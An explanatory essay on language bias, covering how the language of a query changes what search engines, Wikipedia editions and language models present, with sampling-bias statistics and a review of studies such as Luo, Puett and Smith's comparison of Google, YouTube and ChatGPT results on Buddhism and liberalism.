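# Language bias: how the language of a question shapes what search engines and language models present as the truth

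## Search engines, language models and the basics of sampling

Language bias is the tendency of a search engine or an AI language model to present different facts or views depending on the language of the question. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (Chen, 2026) cites tests by Guey and colleagues in which the same model named Alexander Popov as the inventor of the radio when asked in Russian, but Guglielmo Marconi when asked in English or Italian. The paper also describes a similar case, in which the answer for movable-type printing is Bi Sheng in Chinese and Johannes Gutenberg in German. None of these answers is simply wrong. Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895, and Marconi applied for a patent in 1896. But a person who reads only one answer isn't told that the other exists.

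For *A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant* (2023), Luo, Puett and Smith compared two versions of the chatbot ChatGPT in early 2023. The version inside Microsoft's search engine Bing described Buddhism as "a religion and philosophy" in English and as "an atheist religion" in Thai. The version on OpenAI's own site, which had no search engine, described Amitabha, a Buddha whom many East Asian Buddhists venerate, in nearly the same way in every language the researchers tried, and its description resembled Google's top results in English. The two versions got their material in different ways, and a few terms from statistics help describe the difference.

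### Samples, random error and bias

In statistics, a population is everything a question is about, such as all the voters in a country or all the web pages about Buddhism. A sample is the part of the population that somebody examines. Samples differ from populations partly because of random error, which by chance pushes the result up in some samples and down in others. They can also differ because of sampling bias, which occurs when the method of choosing the sample pushes the result in the same direction every time.

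Suppose 60 percent of the people in a town speak one language and 40 percent speak another, and a pollster wants to know how many support a new bridge. Support is 70 percent among speakers of the larger language and 20 percent among speakers of the smaller one, so support in the whole town is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50 percent. But the pollster's interviewers speak only the larger language. After 100 interviews they will report something near 70 percent, with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. After 10,000 interviews the standard error is under half a point, but the result is still about 20 points too high.

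Statisticians express this by splitting the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Variance measures the random error and shrinks as the sample grows. Bias does not depend on the sample size, so the pollster can remove it only by changing the method, either by hiring interviewers who speak the other language or, if a few interviews in that language exist, by giving them more weight. Bias also depends on the target. If the pollster had wanted only the larger group's opinion, 70 percent would have been the right answer and the same interviews would have had no bias. The choice of target matters for search engines and language models too, because people often disagree about what mix of views an answer should reflect.

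### How the systems find an answer

A search engine uses a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. The engine stores the copies in an index, which, like the index of a book, lists the pages where each word occurs. For each query, the engine finds pages that match by shared words or by closeness in meaning, scores them, and puts the highest-scoring pages at the top. Companies keep the scoring formulas secret, but the usual factors include the quality of the match, the links that point to a page, how recent it is, and the user's location and language.

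The first page of results is therefore a small sample from a population that may include millions of pages, and chance plays little part in the selection. Few people look further. Luo and colleagues cite an estimate by the advertising company Chitika that the first page of Google results receives 92 percent of the traffic from an average search. If the formula favours pages in the query language, people will mostly see those pages.

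A language model draws on what it learned in training instead of consulting a list of pages. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model compute a probability for every token that could come next. They then adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole text. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and many facts, most reliably those that the text repeats often.

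The preceding tokens, after the vertical bar in the formula, include the question in whatever language the user wrote it. If Russian texts mostly name Popov as the inventor of the radio and English texts mostly name Marconi, a model that predicts both kinds of text well will complete the Russian sentence with Popov and the English one with Marconi. The training objective doesn't require the two completions to agree.

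Models carry facts from one language to another, but some do it far better than others. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested models on questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Averaged over models, accuracy on the British and American questions fell by 22 to 24 points between English and Yorùbá. On the Nigerian questions it fell by only 9 points, because the models answered fewer of those correctly in English to begin with. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their British and American knowledge when the question came in a Nigerian language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third.

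After this first stage, a model can continue a text but is not yet much use for answering questions. Given one question, it may produce five more. Developers therefore train it again, in a stage called instruction tuning, on requests paired with good answers and usually also on ratings, from people or other models, of which of two answers is better. This makes the model useful but also makes the underlying sample harder to see. A tuned model tends to give a single answer, while a reader looking at ten sources on a results page may notice that they disagree.

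Retrieval-augmented generation combines search with a language model. The system searches for passages relevant to the question and adds a handful of them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. The answer depends on both the retrieved passages and the original training text, and the query language can influence both. Luo and colleagues found that Bing's chatbot by default searched pages in the language of the question, so a French question led to French sites, which is consistent with the Thai answer about Buddhism.

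*Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties* (Pei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the fetched passage matters. Annotators compared Wikipedia articles in Cantonese with the Mandarin articles on the same subjects, and Bavarian articles with German ones. They wrote 472 questions about facts that appeared in the opening section of the Cantonese or Bavarian article but not in the opening of its counterpart. The researchers then asked six models these questions in Mandarin or German. The models consistently failed when they relied on training alone. They did much better when given the Cantonese or Bavarian passage, and translating the Cantonese passages into Mandarin helped further. This suggests that the models failed mostly because they lacked the text's content, not because they couldn't use a text in a small language. The six were open models of modest strength by the standards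 of late 2026, so the best current systems may well know more of these facts unaided.

### How much of the web is in English

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a new copy of part of the web about once a month. Common Crawl describes each copy as "a sample of the web" and tries to keep it representative. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6 percent of the pages in the July 2026 crawl. About 1.5 billion people speak English, according to the 2026 count by the language catalogue Ethnologue, or 18 percent of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. Of these speakers, 372 million, between 4 and 5 percent of the world's population, speak it as a first language.

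| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages, July 2026 | Speakers, first and second language | Share of world population | Page share divided by population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.58% | 1,493 million | 18.0% | 2.3 |
| Turkish | 1.35% | 94 million | 1.1% | 1.2 |
| Persian (speakers in the Iranian variety only) | 0.70% | 82 million | 1.0% | 0.7 |
| Arabic (speakers of the modern standard form) | 0.65% | 335 million | 4.0% | 0.16 |

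A random sample of these pages would be free of sampling bias with respect to the crawl, but it would contain more than twice as much English and about a sixth as much Arabic as a sample drawn in proportion to speakers. Developers filter and reweight the crawl before they train on it, so the mix of languages in any particular model can differ from the crawl's.

Other counts give different figures for English, mostly because they measure different things. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5 percent of websites in mid-August, but it counts each website once, so a one-page site weighs as much as a newspaper's archive. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sorts Common Crawl pages from the same month by all the languages that software detected on them. It found only English on 35.9 percent of pages,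 no English on 37.3 percent, and English mixed with at least one other language on 25.0 percent. English therefore appears on about 61 percent of pages and is the main language on fewer. The same study found that AI had written or edited text on an estimated 32.8 percent of the English-only pages, against 17.0 percent of the pages with no English.

Counts of web pages by language can suffer from sampling bias. A 2009 UNESCO report found that the English share of web pages fell from 75 percent in 1998 to 45 percent in 2005, then appeared to level off. The report suggested that the share was still falling, and that search engines may have been indexing English pages more readily than others.

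### The same subject in different languages

Most websites have no translation. According to OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), some of whose figures are estimates, 15 percent of websites exist in more than one language, as do 33.7 percent of the million most visited. Each language's share of the web would matter less if the non-English part were a translation of the English part, because readers could then get the same content in any of its languages.

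Wikipedia's language editions link articles on the same subject to one another. Hecht and Gergle (2010), in *The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0*, used those links to group 11 million articles by concept, drawing on the 25 largest editions usable in mid-2009. More than 74 percent of the concepts had an article in only one language, and just 6,966, or 0.12 percent, had one in all 25. Editors sometimes forget to add a link, which would make the overlap look smaller than it was, so the researchers had bilingual readers search for matching articles that had not been linked. Even under the assumption most favourable to overlap, 68 percent of concepts appeared in only one language. The English edition was three times the size of the German one but had articles on only about half of the German concepts.

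Articles on the same concept in different languages also differed. Hecht and Gergle compared the links in each article as a rough summary of its content, and found that the longer of two articles contained on average 41 percent of the links in the shorter. Some of that gap reflects linking habits, but some is plainly cultural. For example, the Spanish article on psychology had a section on Latin America's contribution to the field, which the German article lacked.

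They also tested how this affects software. They built a program that scores how closely two concepts are related, based on a set of Wikipedia articles, and ran it on different sets of 10,000 random articles. Excluding pairs that matched a concept with itself, the scores correlated at 0.42 between English sets and at 0.18 between sets in different languages. Random error is enough to make two English sets disagree, but the further drop came with the change of language.

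This evidence is old, and Wikipedia has grown a great deal since. More recently, Taylor, Proven and Areia (2025), in *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias*, compared the research that articles cite. They found that in August 2022 the English edition cited about 2 million scholarly publications, and the 20 other editions together cited roughly 1.5 million that the English one did not. Two articles can support the same fact with different papers, so this is weaker evidence of different content than a missing article would be. In the German edition, 54 percent of the cited publications appeared in no other edition. In the Vietnamese edition, under 10 percent did, and 71 percent were also cited in the English edition.

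The claim that language editions are not translations of one another is safest for the large editions, because some small ones contain many articles translated from a larger related language. Pei and colleagues had 497 Bavarian articles inspected, and more than half were close to direct translations from German, even though only articles longer than their German counterparts had been selected. About a quarter of the Cantonese articles were close to direct translations from Mandarin.

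How much the editions differ also depends on the subject. Chen compared the opening sections of articles on 150 concepts across 20 editions, using software that turns sentences into vectors and measures the distance between them. Such software handles some pairs of languages better than others, so Chen subtracted the distance that the same pair showed on neutral topics such as chemical elements and colours. After this correction, science articles were closer together than the neutral ones, and religious articles were further apart. In politics, the editions described democracy and human rights in much the same way but diverged on censorship and refugees. Religious articles differed most and science articles least with all three versions of the software that Chen tried, although the excess distance for religion was statistically significant with only one.

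*WikiGap* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread belief that English Wikipedia contains everything the other editions do. It cites a 2011 survey in which 93 percent of Wikipedia's editors said they read the English edition, though English was a primary language for only 52 percent. In one of the paper's examples, researchers compared the editions' biographies of Apple's Tim Cook and found that only the Russian one mentioned him in connection with the war between Russia and Ukraine.

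## Language bias defined as a sampling bias

Luo and colleagues model their definition of language bias on sampling bias in statistics. By their definition, language bias occurs when the query language causes "a systematic deviation in sampling information", so that what a platform shows misrepresents "the true coverage of topics and views" in its repository.

The repository is everything the platform could draw on. For Google it is the index of web pages, for YouTube the stock of videos, and for a language model the training text. In shorter versions of the study, published in 2024 in the magazines ACM Queue and Communications of the ACM, Luo and colleagues replaced "their repository" with "the global corpus". The change makes the most difference for a model trained mainly on English, because its answers can match its training text closely and still leave out much of what people have written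 in other languages.

The sample is what the user sees, either a page of search results or a chatbot's answer. A chatbot's answer is a sample in a slightly loose sense, because it includes some of the views in the training text and omits others, although the model doesn't select documents. A deviation is systematic if it goes in the same direction each time somebody asks. "True coverage" is the hardest part to define, because it requires a list of the views and a share for each. These views and their shares form the reference distribution, the standard for judging the sample.

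The researchers give no formula for the bias, but their definition translates easily into one. For a view v and a query in language L:

bias(v, L) = P(system shows v | query in L) − r(v)

Here P is the probability that the system shows the view, and r(v) is the view's share of the reference distribution. A negative value means users see the view too rarely. For a page of search results, P can be the expected share of results that contain the view.

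### A thousand pages about Buddhism

Suppose a repository holds 1,000 pages about Buddhism, of which 600 are in English, 300 in Chinese and 100 in Vietnamese. Ritual is mentioned in 10 percent of the English pages, 50 percent of the Chinese and 80 percent of the Vietnamese, so 60 + 150 + 80 = 290 pages mention it, or 29 percent of the repository. If a search engine answers English queries with English pages only, about 10 percent of the results will mention ritual, which is 19 percentage points below the share in the whole repository.

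The 29 percent figure weights every page equally, so the language with the most pages influences it most. If every language is weighted equally instead, the reference is (10 + 50 + 80) / 3 = 46.7 percent, and the same English results are 36.7 points too low.

| Pages shown | Share that mention ritual | Bias if every page counts equally | Bias if every language counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 10% | −19 points | −36.7 points |
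| Chinese only | 50% | +21 points | +3.3 points |
| Vietnamese only | 80% | +51 points | +33.3 points |

The choice of reference can reverse the direction of the bias. If 40 percent of the results mention ritual, that is 11 points too many by the first standard and 6.7 points too few by the second.

Neither standard is neutral. Counting pages favours languages whose speakers publish a lot, and rewards anyone who fills the web with near-copies. Counting languages gives 100 Vietnamese pages the same weight as 600 English ones, and would give that same weight to a language with only three pages. For a question about what Buddhists do, it might make more sense to weight each view by the number of people who hold it, but nobody has those figures for most topics.

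Luo and colleagues don't settle on one standard. The "true coverage" of a repository suggests counting pages, but they also criticise ChatGPT for relying on mostly English training text, which implies that an answer could mirror its repository exactly and still be at fault. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 pages were in English, 30 in Chinese and 20 in Vietnamese, and the share of pages mentioning ritual in each language stayed the same as before. Then 12.6 percent of all pages would mention ritual. An answer that reflected this mix would be unbiased by page count, but would understate ritual by 34 percentage points if languages counted equally.

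Random error also complicates the measurement. Ten pages drawn at random from the original 1,000 would include an average of 2.9 that mention ritual, but about one draw in six would include one or none. A single page of ten results with one mention of ritual is therefore weak evidence of bias. With fifty results, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a shortfall of 19 points is hard to attribute to chance.

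Earlier work on search engines separated the bias of a ranking from the bias of the material that it ranks. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, collected Twitter's results for 25 political queries during a week of two American presidential debates in December 2015. They scored each tweet between −1 (Republican) and +1 (Democratic) by the leaning of its author. The average score of all the tweets that matched a query was the input bias. For the output bias, they took the average of the first result, of the first two, of the first three and so on, and then averaged those averages, which gives the top results more weight. In a list of five, the first tweet has a weight of 0.46 and the last 0.04. The ranking bias is the difference:

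ranking bias = output bias − input bias

The matching tweets leaned Democratic on average, and Twitter's ranking changed the size of that lean and in some cases its direction.

Weighting by rank would also improve a measurement of language bias, since people look mostly at the top results. The split between input and ranking is less helpful, because a Vietnamese query matches Vietnamese words, so nearly all the matching pages are in Vietnamese before ranking starts. The measured ranking bias could therefore be zero even if 80 percent of the results mentioned ritual. Detecting language bias requires comparing the results with the whole repository, in all its languages.

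### How the study worked

The researchers started with common English search terms about Buddhism, from "Buddhism" and "karma in Buddhism" to the names of well-known teachers. The paper says it used 13 terms, but its appendix lists 14. The researchers translated the terms into German, French, Italian, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai and Nepali, for a total of 12 languages including English. They also searched for terms from politics, history and geography, such as "liberalism", "Cultural Revolution" and "Iran".

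For each term and language, the researchers collected the titles of the top 50 Google results and the top 35 YouTube videos. They always set the location to the United States so that the user's country would not vary along with the language. The Thai results therefore approximate what a Thai speaker in the United States would see, which might differ from what someone in Bangkok would see. The researchers then translated the titles into English with Google's software and corrected the translations by hand.

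To compare two languages, they treated all the titles for one term in one language as a single document. They gave each word in it a weight known as TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

weight = (occurrences of the word in the document) × log(N / number of documents that contain the word)

N is the number of documents, in this case one per language. With 12 languages, a word that occurs in all of them gets a factor of log(12/12) = 0, and a word that occurs in only one gets log 12, or about 2.5. Words like "the" therefore drop out, and the words that set a language apart count most. (The software library that the researchers used, scikit-learn, adds 1 to the logarithm by default, so that shared words keep some weight.)

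Each document is now a list of weights, one for every word in the vocabulary. The cosine similarity of two such lists, a and b, measures how alike their proportions are:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two weights for each word and adds the products. The denominator corrects for the overall size of the weights in each list, so that long documents don't score higher just for being long. A score of 0 means the documents share no weighted words, and a score of 1 means they use the same words in the same proportions. Suppose the weights for "meditation", "ritual" and "retreat" are (3, 0, 2) in English, (2, 0, 1) in French and (1, 4, 0) in Chinese. English and French score 8 / (√13 × √5) = 0.99, while English and Chinese score 3 / (√13 × √17) = 0.20.

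Luo and colleagues chose this measure over a neural network because it is easy to interpret and doesn't add the biases of another trained model. But it compares only words, so two titles that make the same point in different words score low, and a title that praises the Dalai Lama can score high against one that condemns him in similar vocabulary. The researchers warn against taking the scores literally and treat 0.68 and 0.66 as the same. They identified the views themselves by reading the results. They also read the Wikipedia articles, because those vary too much in length for their scores to be comparable.

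### What Google, YouTube and Wikipedia showed

For "Buddhism", the titles of the Google results differed between all pairs of languages, though the European languages formed a loose group with scores of about 0.6 or more. Every language returned pages on the history and basic beliefs of Buddhism. The European results had more on philosophy, therapy and meditation, and the English ones included several retreat centres. The Chinese results included official government sites on how monasteries should operate, and many of the Vietnamese results came from Buddhist organisations. One Thai result was a Facebook page on the difference between Buddhism and the worship of ghosts.

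The gap between European and Asian languages was wider for narrower religious terms. Searches for "karma in Buddhism" in European languages mostly returned definitions. In Vietnamese, eight of the ten first-page results explained how to get rid of bad karma. Similar advice existed in English, including a page called "18 Ways to Create Good Karma", but it ranked around 150th. So a preference for pages in the query language explains only part of the difference. Google also chose different kinds of pages within each language, perhaps because English speakers click on definitions more often.

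For "Dalai Lama", the biography on the Nobel Prize website was always among the top five results in English, French and German. It did not appear in the Chinese results because the site had no Chinese version. A large share of the Chinese results came from addresses ending in .cn, including government sites, and most were about the Dalai Lama's conflict with the Chinese government. Some pages condemned him over self-immolations in Tibet, while others stressed his insistence on peace. Mainland China blocks Google, so the people who see such results are mostly Chinese speakers elsewhere.

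The contrast went the other way for Chögyam Trungpa, a Tibetan teacher who founded meditation centres in the West and had a reputation for heavy drinking and promiscuity. The English results mostly covered his books and teachings, while the Chinese ones included long articles about his conduct. An English reader who read only the first page of results would have missed something important about him.

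YouTube video titles had little in common across languages, even among European languages. A popular Japanese video billed as an explanation of the differences between Buddhist schools covered only Japanese schools. None of the top 20 Chinese videos about the Dalai Lama focused on his advice about life, which was the main subject of the English ones.

The researchers found that Wikipedia's language editions differed in the topics their articles covered but not much in tone or opinion. The German article on Gautama Buddha, the founder of Buddhism, had a long section on when he lived, a question on which German scholars have done much of the research. The English article had a short paragraph on it, and the other editions left it out. The English article on Buddhist meditation surveyed all the major traditions, while the Chinese one covered only Chinese Buddhism. The query language selects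 an edition, and the differences come from what its editors wrote and which books they cited, not from a ranking formula.

Results for a few technical terms hardly varied between languages, such as "Jacobian matrix" (a table of derivatives) and "automatic differentiation" (a way for computers to calculate derivatives). Luo and colleagues suggest that such terms have a fixed definition, a short history and a specialist readership. If nearly every page in every language gives the same definition, a sample from any one language will match the whole. Results for older scientific terms did vary. The English results for "solar system" were all about astronomy, but the Chinese ones included accounts of childhood dreams about it.

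### One chatbot changed with the language and the other did not

The two versions of ChatGPT gave opposite results. Besides the question about Amitabha, the researchers asked the version on OpenAI's own site for a Buddhist story about karma in several languages. The stories had invented plots, and little changed with the language except the characters' names. The Chinese stories, for example, contained no Confucian ideas or Chinese history. The model could write passable Classical Chinese, and even made up quotations in it, but its answers did not include the views associated with the language.

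This version's answers to "What is liberalism?" stressed individual liberty, equality and freedom in every language. The Bing version's English answer called liberalism "a political and moral philosophy". Its Chinese answer also mentioned limits on government power, and its Vietnamese answer included opposition to state intervention in personal and economic life. Bing listed its sources, starting with the Wikipedia edition in the language of the question.

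Only Bing's behaviour fits the definition of language bias, which requires that the query language cause the deviation. This becomes clearer if the formula is split in two, with P̄(v) as the average probability of showing the view across all query languages:

bias(v, L) = [P(v | L) − P̄(v)] + [P̄(v) − r(v)]

The first bracket is the part that changes with the language, and the second is the part that every user gets. On OpenAI's site the first part was close to zero, and Luo and colleagues criticize the second, a default view that reflects mostly British and American sources. In Bing the first part was large. Separating the two is useful because a developer could remove either one without changing the other. Later studies have measured the default view much more thoroughly.

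### Weak points in the evidence

The chatbot results rest on very few trials. The long version of the paper reports that the researchers repeated the Amitabha question "several times", and the 2024 versions report five repetitions per question. The researchers describe typical answers but do not count how many contained each idea. A model that mentioned limits on government in 40 percent of its answers would still have about an 8 percent chance (0.6⁵) of omitting them from five answers in a row.

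Two larger experiments with models of the same period contradict the idea that ChatGPT gave the same answer in every language. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the chatbot, how many people had died in airstrikes. They chose 50 Israeli strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish strikes on Kurds at random from a conflict database, and asked about each strike 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the targeted group's. The model's estimates were 34 percent (±11 points) lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 percent (±12 points) lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. In Hebrew and Turkish, the model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened or to describe a different event. A smaller test of GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict showed the same pattern.

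Steinert and Kazenwadel compared the model's figures with Arabic news reports from the days after the strikes and found them too high in both languages. When the model gave a figure, the Hebrew one was lower and closer to the press reports than the Arabic one. A difference between languages therefore shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one is more accurate.

In *Red AI?*, Zhou and Zhang (2023) put 717 questions to GPT-3.5 in English and Chinese and judged by hand whether the two answers agreed in content. The answers agreed on 85.3 percent of basic science questions, 77.9 percent of political questions overall, and 72.6 percent of political questions about China. The science questions serve as a baseline because they have one correct answer, so a mismatch usually means a mistake. Agreement on political questions about the United States was about as high as on science questions,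 but agreement on those about China was about 13 points lower.

Agreement was also lower on questions of fact than on questions of opinion. For example, the model answered in Chinese that children with rural household registration could attend state schools in Chinese cities, but answered in English that they could not. This may partly reconcile the findings, since Luo and colleagues asked broad questions such as "What is liberalism?", which a model can answer with a stock definition. Variation also depends heavily on the model. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in four languages on 97.9 percent of Swiss popular votes, but a Mistral model did so on 50.0 percent.

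Limits on government have been central to British and American liberalism since John Locke, yet Luo and colleagues say that the British and American view in ChatGPT's answers lacked the limits they found in Chinese and Vietnamese sources. The idea also appears in the paper's own English results, which describe liberalism as letting companies thrive "with minimal government interference". ChatGPT's answers may have left out an important part of British and American liberalism itself. The main Vietnamese example, an article that defines liberalism as a challenge to political power, is by Clark Ruper, an American libertarian, so a page in Vietnamese can be a translation of an American view.

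The paper's Google results for "liberalism" show a difference in attitude across languages. The top English results contained very little criticism and did not mention neoliberalism, while searches in nearly every Asian language returned at least one page about it. The researchers also report a few critical articles in French, German, Italian and Spanish. But their French example looks more like a defence of liberalism, since it comes from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German organisation that promotes liberalism, and has a title about doing away with clichés and misconceptions.

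Some of the translated search terms also differed in meaning from the English ones. The Japanese and Korean terms for "Buddhist meditation" mean only "meditation". The Japanese term for "Kelsang Gyatso" was "Dalai Lama VII", an 18th-century figure, but the English name is also that of a modern teacher who founded a Buddhist movement in Britain. On YouTube, the Russian results for "Cultural Revolution" covered the early Soviet campaign of that name as well as the Chinese one. These differences affect what the user sees, but they come from the meaning of the query and provide little evidence of how a platform samples views on one subject.

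The central finding about search still does not depend on the doubtful examples. The Nobel biography was either in the top five or missing, and the position of the English advice on karma did not depend on a translation. *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results* (2016) had also found that image results follow language. It compared the pictures of women that Google and Bing returned for different countries. Countries with the same language received similar pictures, and there was almost no overlap between countries with different languages. When the researchers restricted the search to sites from each country, the similarity within a language dropped sharply. This means that countries with the same language had different pictures on their own sites, but ordinary searches showed their users many of the same ones.

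### Do users simply want pages they can read?

In the Harvard Gazette's 2024 interview *The answer to your search may depend on where you live*, Luo accepts that the language filter serves a practical purpose, since a first page of results in languages the user can't read would be of little use. She says it can be harmless or even helpful for something like visa requirements. But she argues that machine translation may have made the filter unnecessary, because a platform can now find a page in one language and show it in another.

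The objection justifies the sampling method, but the sample is still unrepresentative. The pollster may have a good reason to interview speakers of only one language, such as a small budget, but still gets the wrong figure for the town. Readability also can't explain why English advice on karma ranked 150th for English speakers. Readability is an even weaker defence for a chatbot, which can read a Vietnamese source and answer in English. When Luo and colleagues asked ChatGPT in English to use Chinese sources, it sometimes did, but only after much trial and error, and they found no wording that worked reliably.

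A better version of the objection is that the query language contains information about what the user wants. Luo and colleagues point out that an English image search for "wedding dress" returns mostly white gowns, and few Japanese kimonos or Indian saris. Many people who enter that query probably want a white gown. For them, the right reference distribution is the range of white gowns, so the results may have little bias. The same results are badly skewed for a student who wants to know what brides wear around the world. The search engine has only the query, so it can't distinguish between these users.

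### How can anyone measure bias without knowing the true mix?

Nobody has a complete list of the world's views on Buddhism, let alone the right share for each. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the full discrepancy would be difficult, and aim only to find out whether one exists. For that purpose they don't need to know the true mix. If two samples differ by more than chance would explain, they can't both match the same population. The formula makes this plain, because the unknown r(v) cancels when one bias is subtracted from the other:

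bias(v, L₁) − bias(v, L₂) = P(v | L₁) − P(v | L₂)

In the 1,000-page example, 10 percent of the English results and 80 percent of the Vietnamese results mention ritual, a difference of 70 percentage points. Whatever the true share is, at least one of these figures must be off by 35 points or more. But two identical samples can both be far from the reference, so a chatbot that gives the same answer in every language may still be biased in all of them.

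To estimate the size of the bias, researchers need to approximate the true mix. Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi (2005), in *Measuring search engine bias*, defined bias as the distance between an engine's results and a fair distribution, which they approximated by pooling the results of several engines. This can reveal when one engine leaves out sites that the others include. But if every engine favours pages in the query language, the pool will too. For language bias, it would make more sense to pool the results for one question across many languages, though researchers would still have to decide how much weight to give each language.

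The argument from two differing samples also assumes that both users should get answers from the same population of facts and views. That assumption is reasonable when they ask who invented the radio. It fails when one asks in Japanese and the other in Italian which number to call in an emergency, and each wants the number for their own country.

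## When answers should differ by language, and when one view is stated as the truth

Whether an answer should change with the query language depends on the kind of question. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) distinguishes general factual questions, which have one correct answer in every language, from questions about a culture or a place, whose answers may legitimately differ. This distinction leaves out questions on which informed people disagree and questions that ask for advice.

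| Kind of question | Example | What the answer should depend on | Should it change with the query language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fact | At what temperature does water freeze? | The evidence | No |
| Locale-dependent question | What is the emergency number? | The user's country | Only if the language is the best available clue to the country |
| Contested question | What is liberalism? | The main views of informed groups | Order and examples may change, but no main view should disappear |
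| Request for advice | Should I take this job? | The user's circumstances and aims | Tone may change, but the substance should not |

A model can score equally well on fixed facts in two languages without giving the same answers in both. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) points out that a model could score 60 percent in each language and fail on entirely different questions. It would then answer only 20 percent of the questions correctly in both.

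Many questions combine several kinds. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. A drug acts on bone the same way everywhere. But the American guideline uses a tool with about ten variables to estimate a patient's risk of a fracture, while the guideline in German-speaking countries uses about 50 more. Asking whether a particular patient should take the drug is a request for advice, and the answer also depends on that patient's health and wishes. Good answers in German and English could therefore describe the drug's effect in the same way, cite different guidelines, and both include questions about the patient.

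### A French question from Haiti

The language of a question is often a poor clue to which country's answer applies. French is an official language in 29 countries, as Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) note in *Location Not Found*, a study of questions whose answers vary by place, such as what the legal drinking age is.

Suppose somebody asks in French what voltage comes out of a wall socket. The answer is 230 volts in France, 120 in Canada and 110 in Haiti. If 900 of every 1,000 such questions come from countries with about 230 volts, 90 from Canada and 10 from Haiti, a model that always answers "230 volts" will be right 90 percent of the time. No other single answer does better, but it will be wrong for every user in Canada and Haiti. More training can't solve this, because the question doesn't include the user's country. The model has to get the country from somewhere else, ask the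 user, or list the voltage for each country.

In the tests by Mor-Lan and colleagues, answers to French questions fitted France more often, and Haiti less often, than they would if each country had equal weight. Part of the gap may reflect the number of French speakers in France, but an answer that gives France's voltage is still wrong for a user in Haiti.

Once a model knows where the user comes from, the query language should stop affecting the answer. In practice it often continues to. Resck and colleagues describe a model that has instructions to answer as a British person, and names Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They tested three open models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages, and measured how often the answers agreed:

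κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 0 means the languages agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. Without a stated nationality, the most consistent model scored 0.58. When the researchers gave it one of eight nationalities, the average rose only to 0.62. The two other models started lower and gained even less. The query language therefore still mattered after the model had better information, though the score doesn't measure whether the answers suited the nationality.

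### Who first flew an aeroplane?

American schools teach that the Wright brothers made the first aeroplane flight, and Brazilian schools teach that Alberto Santos-Dumont did. On 17 December 1903 the Wrights made four flights in North Carolina, the longest covering 260 metres in 59 seconds. Santos-Dumont flew 60 metres and then 220 metres in France in the autumn of 1906.

These dates and distances are facts, and an answer should give the same ones in English and Portuguese. People disagree, though, about what counts as a flight. Supporters of Santos-Dumont point out that the Wrights' machine started from a rail, while his took off on its own wheels, and that no official body observed the Wrights in 1903. Several people did watch the Wrights' flight and one took a photograph, so a Brazilian historian's claim in The Christian Science Monitor's *A century on, Brazil still claims flight's first*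 that "it wasn't documented" is too strong. Most historians ask only whether a flight was powered, sustained and under control, and by that standard the Wrights were first by almost three years.

Who flew the first airplane is contested, but the two sides aren't equally strong. A good answer in either language would say that the Wrights were first by the usual standard, and explain why many Brazilians credit Santos-Dumont. The Portuguese version might reasonably spend more time on Santos-Dumont, because its readers are more likely to have heard of him, though a question in Portuguese may also come from Lisbon, where he is not a national hero.

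### Stating a view as the truth

An answer states a view as the truth if it meets three conditions:

1. It gives one of several views that informed groups hold.
2. It attributes that view to nobody.
3. It doesn't mention the other views.

"The Wright brothers made the first aeroplane flight" meets all three conditions. "Most historians credit the Wright brothers" does not, because it attributes the view, and "The Wright brothers, although many Brazilians credit Santos-Dumont" does not, because it mentions another view. All three sentences favour the Wrights, but only the last two give readers a reason to look further. The first has the same form as "Water freezes at 0 °C", so a reader who doesn't already know about the dispute can't tell a contested question from a fixed fact.

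An answer can meet the conditions and still be correct, as the sentence about the Wrights arguably is. It can meet them in one language or in every language. The Russian answer that names Popov and the English answer that names Marconi each state one view as the truth. ChatGPT's definition of liberalism also did this, and it hardly changed with the language. A page of search results meets the conditions less often, even when all ten sources agree, because each result names its source.

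Without the definition's condition about informed groups, a model would have to mention believers in a flat Earth whenever somebody asked about the planet's shape. But deciding which groups are informed requires a judgement about evidence.

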